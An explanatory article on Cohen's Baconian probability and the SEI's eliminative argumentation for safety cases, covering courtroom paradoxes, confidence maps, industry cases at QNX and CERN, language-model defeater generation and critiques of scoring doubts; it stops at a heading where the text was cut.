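# Cohen's Baconian probability and eliminative argumentation in AI safety cases

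## What is Cohen's Baconian probability, and how does it differ from ordinary probability?

Baconian probability grades how well evidence supports a claim. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1923–2006) developed it in *The Implications of Induction* (1970) and *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). It is named after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed a method for drawing general laws from experiments. A claim's grade rises as it survives harder tests. The grade is a rank, not the chance that the claim is true. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) later adapted the idea to arguments about whether a system is safe.

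In some industries those arguments take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use the general term "assurance case" when the property at issue may be something other than safety. According to *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), an organisation produces a safety case by assessing the hazards, choosing controls for them, and explaining why its test reports and failure analyses show that the controls are adequate. An assessor then has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and so how confident to be in its claims.

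Being confident in a system can mean more than one thing. Suppose a new braking system has made ten thousand stops without a failure, all on dry roads. An assessor might want to know the chance that the brakes will fail on the next stop, and also whether anyone has tried them on ice. Another ten thousand dry stops would improve the estimate of the failure rate but would not test the brakes on ice.

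Ordinary probability is the usual tool for estimating the failure rate. Cohen called it Pascalian, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal. It assigns every claim a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the numbers obey three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) lists. No probability is below 0. A logical truth has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Two familiar rules follow, given the usual definition of independence:

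- P(not-H) = 1 − P(H)
- P(H and K) = P(H) × P(K), when H and K are independent

A fair coin therefore has a 0.5 chance of not landing heads, and a 0.25 chance of landing heads twice in a row. Cohen accepted both rules for games of chance, but he disagreed with people who applied them to every judgement about evidence.

### Counting instances and varying circumstances

Bacon criticized a habit of reasoning that the braking example invites, in which people see many cases of a thing, find no exception, and conclude that the rule is general. He derided this "simply listing positive instances" because it reaches conclusions from too few facts, and a single counterexample can overturn them. Two centuries later, John Stuart Mill described it as the natural induction of "uninquiring minds" (quoted in Stein, *Behavioral probability*).

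Bacon proposed compiling tables instead. An investigator studying heat would list cases where heat occurs, such as lightning or the sun's rays at noon, then closely similar cases where it doesn't, and then cases where it is present to a greater or lesser degree. The investigator would look for a feature that is present whenever heat is present, absent whenever heat is absent, and rises and falls with it. On this view, support for a law grows with the variety of relevant circumstances in which it has held. Bacon also meant to establish degrees of certainty, but he never explained how to assign them.

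Cohen called his procedure the method of relevant variables, and Graydon sets out its steps. Investigators start by listing the relevant variables in a field of enquiry. A relevant variable is a type of circumstance known to have falsified at least one generalisation in the field. Investigators then order the list by power to falsify, from most to least. They have no formula for this and rely on what Cohen described as "empirically influenced judgements of relative importance".

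They use the list to build a series of tests, t1, t2 and so on up to tn. Each test varies one new variable along with all the earlier ones, so a generalisation that passes t3 must also pass t1 and t2. The last test a generalisation passes determines its grade. Cohen wrote this grade as i|n (the bar does not mean division), where ti is the last test passed and n is the number of tests in the series.

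The lowest level of testing is hardly a test. The philosopher Isaac Levi explains in his memoir *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (2008) that the investigator looks at instances under normal circumstances and, finding no exception, awards the grade 1|n. If the investigator also varies the most important variable, the grade can rise to 2|n.

Cohen illustrated this with Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and tested whether bees would return to it. A returning bee does not prove much about colour, since it might be recognising the food source by its shape or smell. So von Frisch also varied the shape, the smell and other circumstances.

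A simplified version with two variables, in an order chosen for the example, shows how the grades work. In t1 the sugar sits on the blue card and nothing else changes. In t2 the experimenter also varies the shape. In t3 the experimenter varies shape and odour together, because bees might manage without either cue alone but not without both. Suppose the bees still find the sugar in t2 but fail in t3. The generalisation "bees find food by its colour" then has grade 2|3, and the change in odour is the most likely cause of the failure. Levi points out that the generalisation can still be held true in the domain that the passed tests cover. But a rival hypothesis in the same field that passes t3 has better support, because it passes every test the first one passed and at least one more.

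Suppose the experimenter now runs t2 a thousand times. If the later runs go badly, they may show that the first result was a mistake, and the grade then falls to 1|3. If they all go well, the grade stays the same. It cannot reach 3|3, because the experimenter never changed the smell.

Cohen applied the same reasoning to statistical claims, such as the claim that a component fails at a certain rate. A larger sample gives a higher coefficient of confidence in the estimate, and anyone with time and money can get one. Time and money may not be enough to get a higher inductive grade, which depends on whether the estimate holds up when the relevant variables change. According to Graydon, the grade reflects whether the investigators sampled the population named in the claim or some materially different part of it. For example, ten thousand stops on dry roads are an excellent sample of dry-road stops,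 but they don't test whether an estimate holds on wet roads.

### From a tested rule to a single case

A court has to judge one defendant, and an assessor one system, so both need a way to apply a grade for generalisations to a single case. Cohen did this through rules of inference. The generalisation "all Rs are Ss" licenses the rule "from the fact that this is an R, infer that it is an S". The Baconian probability of "this is an S", given "this is an R", is the grade of the generalisation behind the rule. If the generalisation about bees and colour has grade 2|3, so does the prediction that this bee, having fed at the blue card, will come back to it.

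This rests on the idea that a probability grades how well something can be proved. Levi credits Cohen with noticing that the idea fits two different formal systems. In the Pascalian system we can infer from a rule that an S will occur with probability r, whereas in the Baconian system we can infer that an S will occur, and the grade reflects how severely people have tested the rule. Stein quotes a 1979 paper in which Cohen wrote that Baconian functions grade by "the extent to which all relevant facts are specified in the evidence". Relevant facts that nobody has investigated therefore keep the grade down, even when nothing suggests they are unfavourable.

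The two systems obey different rules. Writing B for a Baconian grade, the rule for conjunction is:

- B(H and K) = the lower of B(H) and B(K)

If one claim has survived the tests up to t4 and another in the same field has survived only those up to t2, then the pair has survived the tests up to t2. Nothing is multiplied, and adding a further well-tested claim costs nothing. The rule for negation is:

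- if B(H) is above 0, then B(not-H) = 0

The reason is clearest at the lowest level of support. The observations that let "all Rs are Ss" pass the first test, t1, are counterexamples to "no Rs are Ss", so "no Rs are Ss" cannot pass that test.

Smokler (1990), in *Assessing Inductive Logics Empirically*, states the same two rules and compares them with the standard ones in an example about a Swede called Peterson. Give "Peterson is a Protestant" a Pascalian probability of 0.9, and "Peterson is not a Protestant" must have 0.1. Give it a Baconian grade of 0.9 and its negation has 0. (Smokler's decimal is a convenience, since for Cohen the numeral would only mark a rank.)

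Readers used to ordinary probability are most likely to misunderstand a Baconian 0. It means that the evidence gives a claim no support, so a claim and its negation can both have probability 0. In ordinary, or Pascalian, probability, the negation would have to have probability 1. Before anyone had put out sugar to test bees, "bees discriminate between colours" and its negation both had a Baconian probability of 0. When a claim has support, its negation gets 0, but that doesn't mean the negation has been refuted. Cohen based his system on a logic of degrees of necessity, in which whatever is necessary to some degree is also true. According to Levi, he dropped that condition for the lower degrees, so a generalisation can have positive support and still be false.

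The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg posed in 1961, illustrates both rules. A fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one will win. The probability that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, which seems high enough for anyone to accept that it will lose. But a person who accepts this of each ticket, and also accepts what follows from the things they accept, must conclude that no ticket will win. Kyburg responded by dropping the requirement that people accept the consequences of what they accept, but Cohen could keep it. On his scale, "this ticket will lose" and "this ticket will win" both have grade 0, because no tested law connects a particular ticket with either result, so the sensible course is to suspend judgement.

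The economist G. L. S. Shackle devised a formal structure similar to Cohen's in the late 1940s to measure potential surprise. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, a later theory of how people should revise their beliefs, also resemble Cohen's structure. Levi, who had worked on such measures himself, considers Cohen original in tying the grades to the testing of laws.

### The courtroom arguments

Cohen drew largely on trials to argue that people need his rules, which their consistency alone does not show. In a civil suit, the plaintiff must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, which is naturally read as a probability above 0.5.

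Suppose the plaintiff has to prove two independent things, such as that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The plaintiff proves each to a probability of 0.7. Both elements meet the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the plaintiff loses. Common-law courts arguably treat the case as proved if each element is proved instead. Cohen's conjunction rule gives that result because it makes the whole case as strong as its weakest element.

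The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several answers from defenders of ordinary probability. Philip Dawid proposed in 1987 that courts should measure support by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. By this measure, several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. But Rafal Urbaniak showed in 2019 that the ratio for a compound claim can still be lower than the ratio for either of its parts. Others propose that courts judge the whole story against all the evidence instead of grading each element separately.

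Another reply is that if the two elements are independent and the figures are right, plaintiffs in this position are in the wrong slightly more often than not, whichever logic is used. The same applies in engineering. If ten independent safeguards must all work and each has a 0.9 chance of working, all ten will work only about 35% of the time. Taking the lowest of ten Baconian grades is useful for identifying the least tested safeguard, but it doesn't estimate the accumulated risk.

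Cohen's best-known example shows the other difficulty. A thousand people are seated at a rodeo, and everyone agrees that only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. If only the balance of probabilities matters, the organisers win their suit against A and, by the same reasoning, against every other spectator. They could then collect a thousand admission fees although 499 people had already paid.

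Cohen blamed the rule for negation, under which P(not-H) must equal 1 − P(H). If this rule applies, the two parties to a lawsuit divide a fixed amount of merit, so one side's case can be stronger only if the other's is weaker. Yet lawyers do say that the defence is equally good in two lawsuits while the plaintiff's case is stronger in one of them. Cohen preferred to see a trial as a contest of strength, in which each side's case is as strong as its own evidence makes it and both may be weak. He had some judicial support, since a Massachusetts judge remarked in 1940 that the greater number of coloured cars than black ones would not by itself justify a finding that an undescribed car was coloured.

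David Kaye, a legal scholar, replied that ordinary probability can accommodate the intuition. When a plaintiff offers only a statistic, the evidence is suspiciously thin, so the court should lower its probability that the claim is true. This reply works where the plaintiff could have produced more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is less convincing in the rodeo case, because the lack of evidence is part of the example and is nobody's fault. After a further exchange with Cohen, Kaye still held in *Paradoxes, Gedanken Experiments and the Burden of Proof* (1981) that the burden of proof in civil cases can be explained without Cohen's "esoteric mathematical structure".

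In *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence*, Ferdinand Schoeman (1987) examined all six of the legal paradoxes in Cohen's book. He concluded that mathematical probability and the law conflict only where courts, for policy reasons, pursue something besides accuracy. For example, a court might refuse to find against someone because the practice would be unfair, but that refusal is no evidence against the probability calculus. Cohen replied in *On Analyzing the Standards of Forensic Evidence* that Schoeman had underrated his case. He added a seventh argument but conceded that the second of the original six should be dropped.

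Another of Cohen's objections about negation matters more for safety. Suppose the only evidence that a man spent the night at a bar is a rumour. If the claim has a low probability given the rumour, then the claim that he was somewhere else must have a high probability. But a rumour that he was at the bar is hardly strong evidence that he wasn't. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. If it is barely above 1 for the claim, it is barely below 1 for the negation, so the rumour is only weak evidence about either.

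Stein traces an older proposal within the Pascalian tradition to Charles Peirce and John Maynard Keynes. It pairs each probability with a weight, which measures the amount of relevant knowledge behind that probability. Stein, who sides with Cohen, objects that nobody can say whether a high probability with little weight is more dependable than a low one with a lot. That is a real difficulty, but the proposal lets someone keep the usual axioms and still record how much has gone unexamined. The courtroom cases are a good argument that one probability figure is not enough to justify a verdict, but a much weaker argument that the figure should obey different axioms.

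### How far the grades can be compared

Cohen thought Baconian probability suited some areas of judgement and not others, and he did not offer it as a replacement for ordinary probability. He also limited how its grades could be used.

Baconian grades are ordinal. A hypothesis at 4|5 has better support than one at 3|5 in the same field, but the grades don't show how much better, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. Cohen made them ordinal because variables differ in their power to expose a false hypothesis. He suggested that for claims about birds' plumage, whether the birds are mating is perhaps a more relevant variable than temperature. Adding or averaging the grades is therefore meaningless. This matters because the SEI engineers use the same notation for a count of eliminated doubts.

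Grades from different fields mostly cannot be compared, because each field has its own list of variables, and the lists differ in length, complexity and importance. A 3|5 for a claim about bees cannot be compared with a 3|5 for a claim about a drug's toxicity. The two ends of the scale are exceptions, since zero always means no resistance to the relevant variables and the top grade always means full resistance. But even the top grade covers only the variables on the list, which Levi says comes from the investigator's background knowledge. The list leaves out any danger that nobody in the field has recognised.

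This also restricts the conjunction rule, which takes the lower of two grades and so requires that they be comparable. Suppose one claim in a safety case concerns metal fatigue and another concerns how operators behave under stress. If both have intermediate grades on their own scales, the rule assigns no grade to their conjunction.

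## How does eliminative argumentation build a safety case out of doubts?

A safety case usually combines claims from several fields, and Cohen's grades mostly cannot be compared across fields. The SEI engineers kept Cohen's principle of eliminative induction, which supports a claim by ruling out ways it could be false. They applied it to a list of doubts about one particular argument rather than trying to draw up an ordered series of tests for each field.

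Engineers could draw a diagram linking "the system is safe" to a set of test reports, but they had no agreed way to decide how much confidence the diagram justified, or which extra evidence would justify more. To fill this gap, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, asked whether confidence means how likely a claim is to be true or how justified people are in believing it, and chose the second. They argued that confidence grows as engineers identify reasons for doubt and remove them, and that it has "little or nothing to do with" the claim's Pascalian probability. By 2015 they were calling the method eliminative argumentation. In the slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defined confidence as "absence of doubt" and said that evidence supports a claim only indirectly, by eliminating doubts about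 it.

### Three kinds of defeater

Eliminative induction requires engineers to remove doubts but gives them no method for finding any. To find them, SEI researchers turned to work on defeasible reasoning, reasoning that can be convincing and still be overturned by new information. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in 1958 that practical arguments rarely work like logical proofs. People offer data for a claim and rely on a rule, often unstated, to connect the two. They hedge the claim with a word like "presumably" because the rule has exceptions.

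Goodenough and colleagues write this pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the other letters are exceptions. The list ends in dots because nobody ever has all the exceptions. The philosopher John Pollock called the exceptions defeaters and distinguished those that attack a conclusion from those that attack the rule behind it. Henry Prakken, who works on formal models of argument, drew attention to a third kind, which attacks the evidence.

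A short conference paper from 2013, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrates all three with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird":

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Tweety is really a bat.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is sound. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is still a juvenile.

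If Tweety is a bat, the conclusion is still true, because bats can fly, but this argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. If Tweety is a juvenile, it may or may not be able to fly. Only the rebutting defeater makes the claim false. In the SEI's account, this difference matters little, because all three are reasons for doubt that engineers have to deal with. The types mainly guide the search for doubts. Engineers look for counterexamples to every claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each inference would fail.

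A confidence map is a diagram of the resulting argument that links claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. By convention, rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless" and undermining defeaters begin with "But".

### The keypad example

The 2013 paper applies the method to an invented safety case for a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The engineers first claim that they have mitigated entry errors caused by the keypad's design. They then ask what would make this claim false, and list three faults. A user might press two keys at once, different users might read the markings differently, or a single press might register twice. The rest of the case has to deal with these faults.

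The engineers also write out the inference rule that an ordinary safety case leaves unstated. Here the rule is that if they have mitigated every keypad fault they identified, they have mitigated the entry errors. An obvious undercutting defeater is that they may have missed a fault.

Goodenough and colleagues develop only the second fault in detail. The claim is now "keypad markings are unambiguous", and it has two rebutting defeaters. Experts might find ambiguous markings in a design review, or users might make mistakes because they misread the keys. The engineers answer the first defeater with a design review that found no ambiguities, and the second with logs that show no user errors. The original safety case stopped there. In eliminative argumentation, the engineers also question their evidence and the inferences they draw from it.

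| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review found no ambiguities | The reviewed design is not the current one | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Design review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
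| Logs show no user errors | The users were atypical | Undercutting | Remains |
| Logs show no user errors | The usage conditions were atypical | Undercutting | Remains |

The full map contains eight defeaters, but only the six in the table count towards confidence in the claim. These six are the leaves of the map, where the engineers stopped refining their doubts. The other two, both rebutting defeaters, are not counted because the engineers have broken them down into these more specific doubts. Four of the six have been eliminated, so the authors write the confidence in the claim as 4|6, read "four out of six". They find the two that remain, which they call residual doubt, more interesting than the full six.

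An engineer can use the two remaining doubts to decide what to do next. If the users in the trials were all employees of the manufacturer, for example, the engineer should run trials with nurses. If the trials took place in a quiet, well-lit room, the engineer should repeat them on a busy ward at night. Another hundred trials with the same people in the same room would address neither doubt.

The new trials might show that some users do misread the keys. When a defeater turns out to be true, Goodenough and colleagues allow either fixing the system or changing the claim. The manufacturer could relabel the keys, or it could claim only that the markings are unambiguous to trained staff in good light and tell customers about the restriction.

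The example also depends on judgement. Only one of the four eliminations is backed by a further claim, that the review followed accepted practice for reviewing how people interact with devices. The other three have no supporting argument. That is reasonable in an illustration, but anyone assessing a real device would want to know how the engineers decided that they had run enough trials.

### What a passed test is worth

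The 2013 paper calls a passed test "meaningless" by itself, because it adds confidence only when someone can name a doubt that it removes. In a simple example from the 2012 report, a program has four blocks of code, and the engineers want to rule out any error so gross that a block would fail every time it ran. One test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully, which removes the doubt about those three blocks but not about block 3. Running the same test again would remove no more doubts, while one successful test that includes block 3 would remove the last one.

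The test result is also open to doubt. The method for telling success from failure may be wrong, the engineers may have tested an old version of the program, or they may be mistaken about which blocks ran.

Most sensible tests satisfy this rule, because they remove some doubt and the engineers only have to say which. Even a long series of similar tests can count. If the doubt is that the system might fail more than once in 15,000 trials, 15,000 successful trials remove it. Another 15,000 successes would not increase confidence that the system meets that limit, though they could help support a claim of a lower failure rate.

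### When to stop looking for doubts

Engineers can doubt the answer to any doubt, so the process might never end. Goodenough and colleagues accept this in principle and say that most people find it "disturbing" at first. In practice, engineers stop when a claim or defeater seems so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and mark that place with a shaded circle. Goodenough and colleagues point out that everyone who writes a safety case stops somewhere. With a confidence map, a reviewer can see where the engineers stopped and disagree with them.

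This answers the worry about endless doubts well, but it answers the worry about an incomplete list less well, because a reviewer can challenge a shaded circle but not a doubt that nobody thought to put on the map. The SEI report compares the problem to hazard analysis, which engineers still find worth doing even though it is also unlikely to identify every hazard.

Two of them returned to the point a decade later with engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) concede that when engineers list doubts, reviewers have to ask whether the list is complete instead of whether the sub-claims fully support the main claim. The engineers need a separate argument for completeness, for example that experienced people used a systematic method to list the ways a component can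 fail. Even then some doubt remains, and the engineers should report it as a risk.

The same authors prefer "resolve" to "eliminate" because engineers often cannot remove a doubt and can only reduce it to a level they are willing to accept. A closed defeater in a practitioner's safety case may therefore not have been proved false.

### Use in industry

Practitioners mostly recommend the method as a remedy for confirmation bias. The standard example of this bias is the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and that their work had become a paperwork exercise.

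BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, has published the most concrete account of what changes when engineers start looking for doubts. According to Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the company prepared six assurance cases for the operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers switched to eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems they had missed before. They fixed some immediately. Others took longer, and the company sent the certification body thirteen formal requests, each admitting a departure from the standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

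One of the problems concerned static analysis, in which a tool checks code for errors without running it. QNX required programmers to publish the results with every code change they submitted for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether programmers were following the process, and the programmers said yes. This time they asked whether anyone could think of a time when programmers had not followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the resubmitted version did not always come with new results. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

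The engineers also found that bulletins about safety-related bugs did not always reach customers on schedule, and that the faults they injected to test the system's core did not accurately represent random errors in the field. Hobbs admits that ordinary audits could have found all three problems, although they had not. The company had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at a familiar product in a new way. QNX got these results without calculating a score, and its engineers were still exploring whether they could put numbers on the argument.

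The largest public example concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. A stray beam can damage the machine, so a protection system must detect the problem and divert the beam into a graphite block within 400 microseconds. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes a case for this system that four engineers wrote in about three months, mostly from public documents. One claim in the case is that the loss of the "beam permit", a signal that allows the machine to keep running, will reach the beam-dumping equipment in under 100 microseconds. The claim's defeaters include a damaged signal line and a power failure. The designers had already dealt with the damaged line by making the system fail safe. A broken line carries no signal, and the absence of a signal triggers a dump.

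The case has about 500 elements, of which 105 are defeaters. Ten of these defeaters exposed unmitigated risks, and CERN's experts confirmed that they were valid. The team separated doubts it had not yet answered from doubts it had left unresolved but considered acceptable. It also tracked how quickly new defeaters were appearing, which helped it judge when it understood the system well enough to ask CERN probing questions.

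A later evaluation by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, puts the effort at 91.9 working days, a tiny cost compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. They asked CERN's experts about the defeaters that the documents had not covered. The experts confirmed all of them and added only a handful. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method finds most of the valid doubts and raises few invalid ones. The first claim is less secure than the second, because the comparison would miss any doubt that neither group thought of. The three CERN experts also co-wrote the paper.

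In the doctoral dissertation *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Simon Diemert (2026), who works at the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, recalls a case in which the method affected a decision: the deployment of a high-risk piece of infrastructure was delayed because of doubts that emerged while engineers were preparing its assurance case. Much of the published experience with the method comes from this consultancy and its collaborators, who also build software for drawing these arguments. Their accounts are good evidence that engineers can use the method to find real problems in real systems, but none includes a controlled comparison with another way of reviewing a safety case.

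### Defeaters proposed by language models

Finding defeaters takes experience and imagination, and engineers have blind spots, so several groups have asked language models for suggestions. Gohar and Lutz (2024) reported in *CoDefeater* that models could find both known and unforeseen defeaters for two systems.

A more detailed experiment gave worse results. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues took nine fragments of published cases, eight from the CERN case and one from an air traffic control system. They removed the defeaters and asked the model to supply some. Two assessors rated the answers from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). With no example and no background on the system, the model averaged 4.72. One worked example improved this to 2.94, or moderately reasonable. Background alone gave 4.00,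 and background with an example gave 3.89, so adding background to the example made the answers worse. With only nine fragments, that finding may not hold elsewhere.

A model was more useful to practitioners when they treated it as an assistant. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes two studies. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. About 52% were specific about what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered, and only about 5% were beyond repair. In the other, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, so each produced doubts that the other did not. Diemert, who collaborated on this research, puts the share of useful suggestions lower, at about 25%.

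Viger argues that this is a relatively safe job for a language model, because an invented doubt only wastes engineers' time, while invented evidence may make them too confident. That is right about any single doubt, but a long list of them could still persuade a team that it had thought of everything. In 2025 Patrick Graydon raised the related concern that many people now use "defeater" for ordinary hazards and failures instead of flaws in reasoning, and that a general search for defeaters may be no substitute for a proper safety analysis. The CERN material fits this description. Of the twenty original defeaters in the nine fragments, sixteen rebut a claim, mostly by naming a way equipment or communications could fail.

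The GPT-4 models in these experiments are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably make better suggestions. Someone would still have to decide which suggestions were good, and experts disagree about that. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) examined the scores that two reviewers had given to the defeaters from Viger's research. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.442. For one group of defeaters, the reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the model had explained why the flaw mattered.

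Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, and report an average F1 (a measure of accuracy) of 0.84 out of 1. They tested it on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, and appear to have counted a match with either reviewer as correct. Every disagreement over the flaw or the reason for it was between a 1 and a 2, so either score would have matched one of the reviewers. When the researchers compared the program with each reviewer separately on these two items, kappa never rose above 0.34, and it was close to zero for the CERN defeaters. The program gave the top score in 169 of 184 ratings, so it would be little help to an engineer deciding which doubts to pursue.

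## Does the number of eliminated doubts measure confidence?

QNX's engineers found their problems without using SEI's score, so looking for doubts can be worthwhile even if counting them is not.

### How a rank became a count

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, extended Cohen's grades to chains of reasoning. According to Graydon, Schum's main example was a witness who testifies that an event happened. The reasoning from the testimony to the event has three steps: the witness believes what they say (veracity), the belief matches what they sensed (objectivity), and their senses recorded the event correctly (observational sensitivity). A court can ask a list of questions about each step and grade the step by how far up the list the witness gives satisfactory answers.

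Schum also wanted longer chains to be weaker, so he added up the unanswered questions. If two questions about veracity, one about objectivity and three about the witness's senses are still open, belief in the event rests on six unanswered questions. In an early version, he put the totals into a single expression, with the number of answered questions above the line and the number of all questions below it. Yet he repeatedly wrote that Baconian grades "cannot be meaningfully combined in any algebraic way".

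Graydon suggests that Schum meant the totals only to illustrate why a higher grade deserves more confidence. On this reading, one witness's account has at least as much support as another's if it does at least as well on all three steps. If one witness is more truthful and the other has better eyesight, we can't tell from the grades which to believe.

Goodenough and colleagues at the SEI worked from Schum's summary of Cohen and dropped the conditions that made Cohen's grades a ranking. Their doubts did not have to come from an established list for the field or be in order of importance, and eliminating one doubt did not imply that the others had been eliminated. To score a higher-level claim, they pooled the doubts about its sub-claims, removed duplicates, added any doubts about the claim itself, and counted again.

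In the program with four blocks of code, the successful test missed block 3, so it eliminated three of the four doubts about the blocks. The engineers had also eliminated the only doubt about the inference, but none of the three doubts about the evidence, so the total was 4|8.

One of the three open doubts was whether the engineers had tested the current version. If they had not, the test result would provide little evidence about that version, and the score would fall from 4|8 to 1|8. Goodenough and colleagues say that the eight doubts have no dependencies, but three of the four eliminations depend on evidence that nobody had checked.

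### Graydon's objections and SEI's replies

Graydon's first objection is that doubts differ in importance. Suppose a claim about software rests on a test report. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version. Another is that random bit flips in a computer's memory corrupted the report while someone was typing it. The second is extremely unlikely, yet eliminating either one raises the score from 0|2 to 1|2.

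SEI's engineers had anticipated this objection. In a 2013 paper that Graydon quotes, they agreed that doubts are unlikely to be equally important, but argued that developers would not list trivial ones, just as they would not pad a safety case with negligible hazards. This answers the bit-flip example, but not cases where both doubts belong on the list. An engineer should ask both whether the tests used the right version and whether there were enough of them, but there is no reason to think the two questions matter equally.

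The loss of Cohen's ordering causes a related problem. Suppose two teams start with the same four doubts. One team eliminates three minor doubts but cannot show which version of the software it tested, and scores 3|4. The other eliminates the doubt about the version and one minor doubt, and scores 2|4. The first team has the higher score but probably the weaker case. This could not happen on Cohen's scale, because each test includes the earlier ones.

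Graydon asks engineers only to have some ranking of doubts, not to investigate them in a fixed sequence, and he admits that they may lack the evidence to rank them. Even without a ranking, a team's case improves if it keeps its list of doubts fixed and eliminates one more while those already eliminated stay eliminated. SEI's statement that 2|3 gives more support than 1|3 is correct in that situation, but not as a general rule.

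Scores for different arguments are even harder to compare, as SEI's own four-block program shows. There are two paths through the program, one using block 2 and the other using block 3. Engineers can argue that no block contains a gross error, or that no path does. The same successful test then gives different scores:

| How the engineers divide the doubt | Before the test | After the test | Doubts left |
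|---|---|---|---|
| By block | 0\|4 | 3\|4 | Block 3 |
| By path | 0\|2 | 1\|2 | The path through block 3 |

Goodenough and colleagues conclude that scores based on the number of eliminated doubts cannot be compared directly. Graydon adds that two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty differently. A regulator therefore could not use the scores to set a pass mark or choose between two suppliers.

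SEI also replies that practitioners should focus on the number of doubts that remain, because these are the work still to be done. After the test, the two methods agree, since each leaves one doubt. Before the test, however, one method lists four doubts and the other lists two, although both sets of engineers know equally little. The number of remaining doubts is therefore no more comparable than the score. SEI's reply is a good defence of reading the list of doubts, but in making it SEI gives up the claim that counting them measures confidence.

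Goodenough and colleagues also compare the count with an ordinary probability. If each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a gross error, the program has about a 99.6% chance of being free of such errors before anyone runs it, and a 99.9% chance after the test. The count rises from 0|4 to 3|4, which they think better explains why confidence should grow. The count records what the test achieved, but someone deciding whether to release the program would also want to know that gross errors were improbable from the start.

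Graydon says the count may still be useful. Most doubts in real cases may be similar enough in importance for the errors to be small, but he found no study that had checked this. He asks researchers to identify a benefit and show that the count provides it, and that the benefit outweighs the harm done when a weaker case gets a higher score. In the meantime, he wants them to stop calling the count Baconian probability. He does not object to searching for doubts. In 2011 he and his co-authors proposed a method in which engineers explain why the remaining gaps in a case are acceptable, without scoring them.

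### Turning the count into a probability curve

In 2016, Duan and colleagues proposed converting the count into a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that statisticians often use to describe uncertainty about a proportion. They set the two parameters that determine its shape, α and β, to the number of eliminated doubts and the number remaining, respectively. A score of 4|5 gives α = 4 and β = 1, while 8|10 gives α = 8 and β = 2.

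Both curves have a mean of 0.8, but the curve for 8|10 is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.16 for 4|5. Duan and colleagues say that 8|10 should therefore inspire more confidence, because the engineers have found and dealt with more doubts. SEI's advice implies the opposite, since 8|10 leaves two doubts and 4|5 leaves only one.

An engineer can turn 4|5 into 8|10 by splitting every doubt in two, without learning anything new. The narrower curve for 8|10 would be reasonable if each doubt were a separate trial of equal value, like repeated tosses used to estimate a coin's bias. For the four-block program, counting blocks gives α = 3 and β = 1, a curve with a mean of 0.75. Counting paths gives α = 1 and β = 1, a flat line that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The mathematics of the curve is sound, but its inputs depend on how someone divided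 up the doubts, so the same test of the same program can produce moderate confidence or complete ignorance.

### The approach of Assurance 2.0

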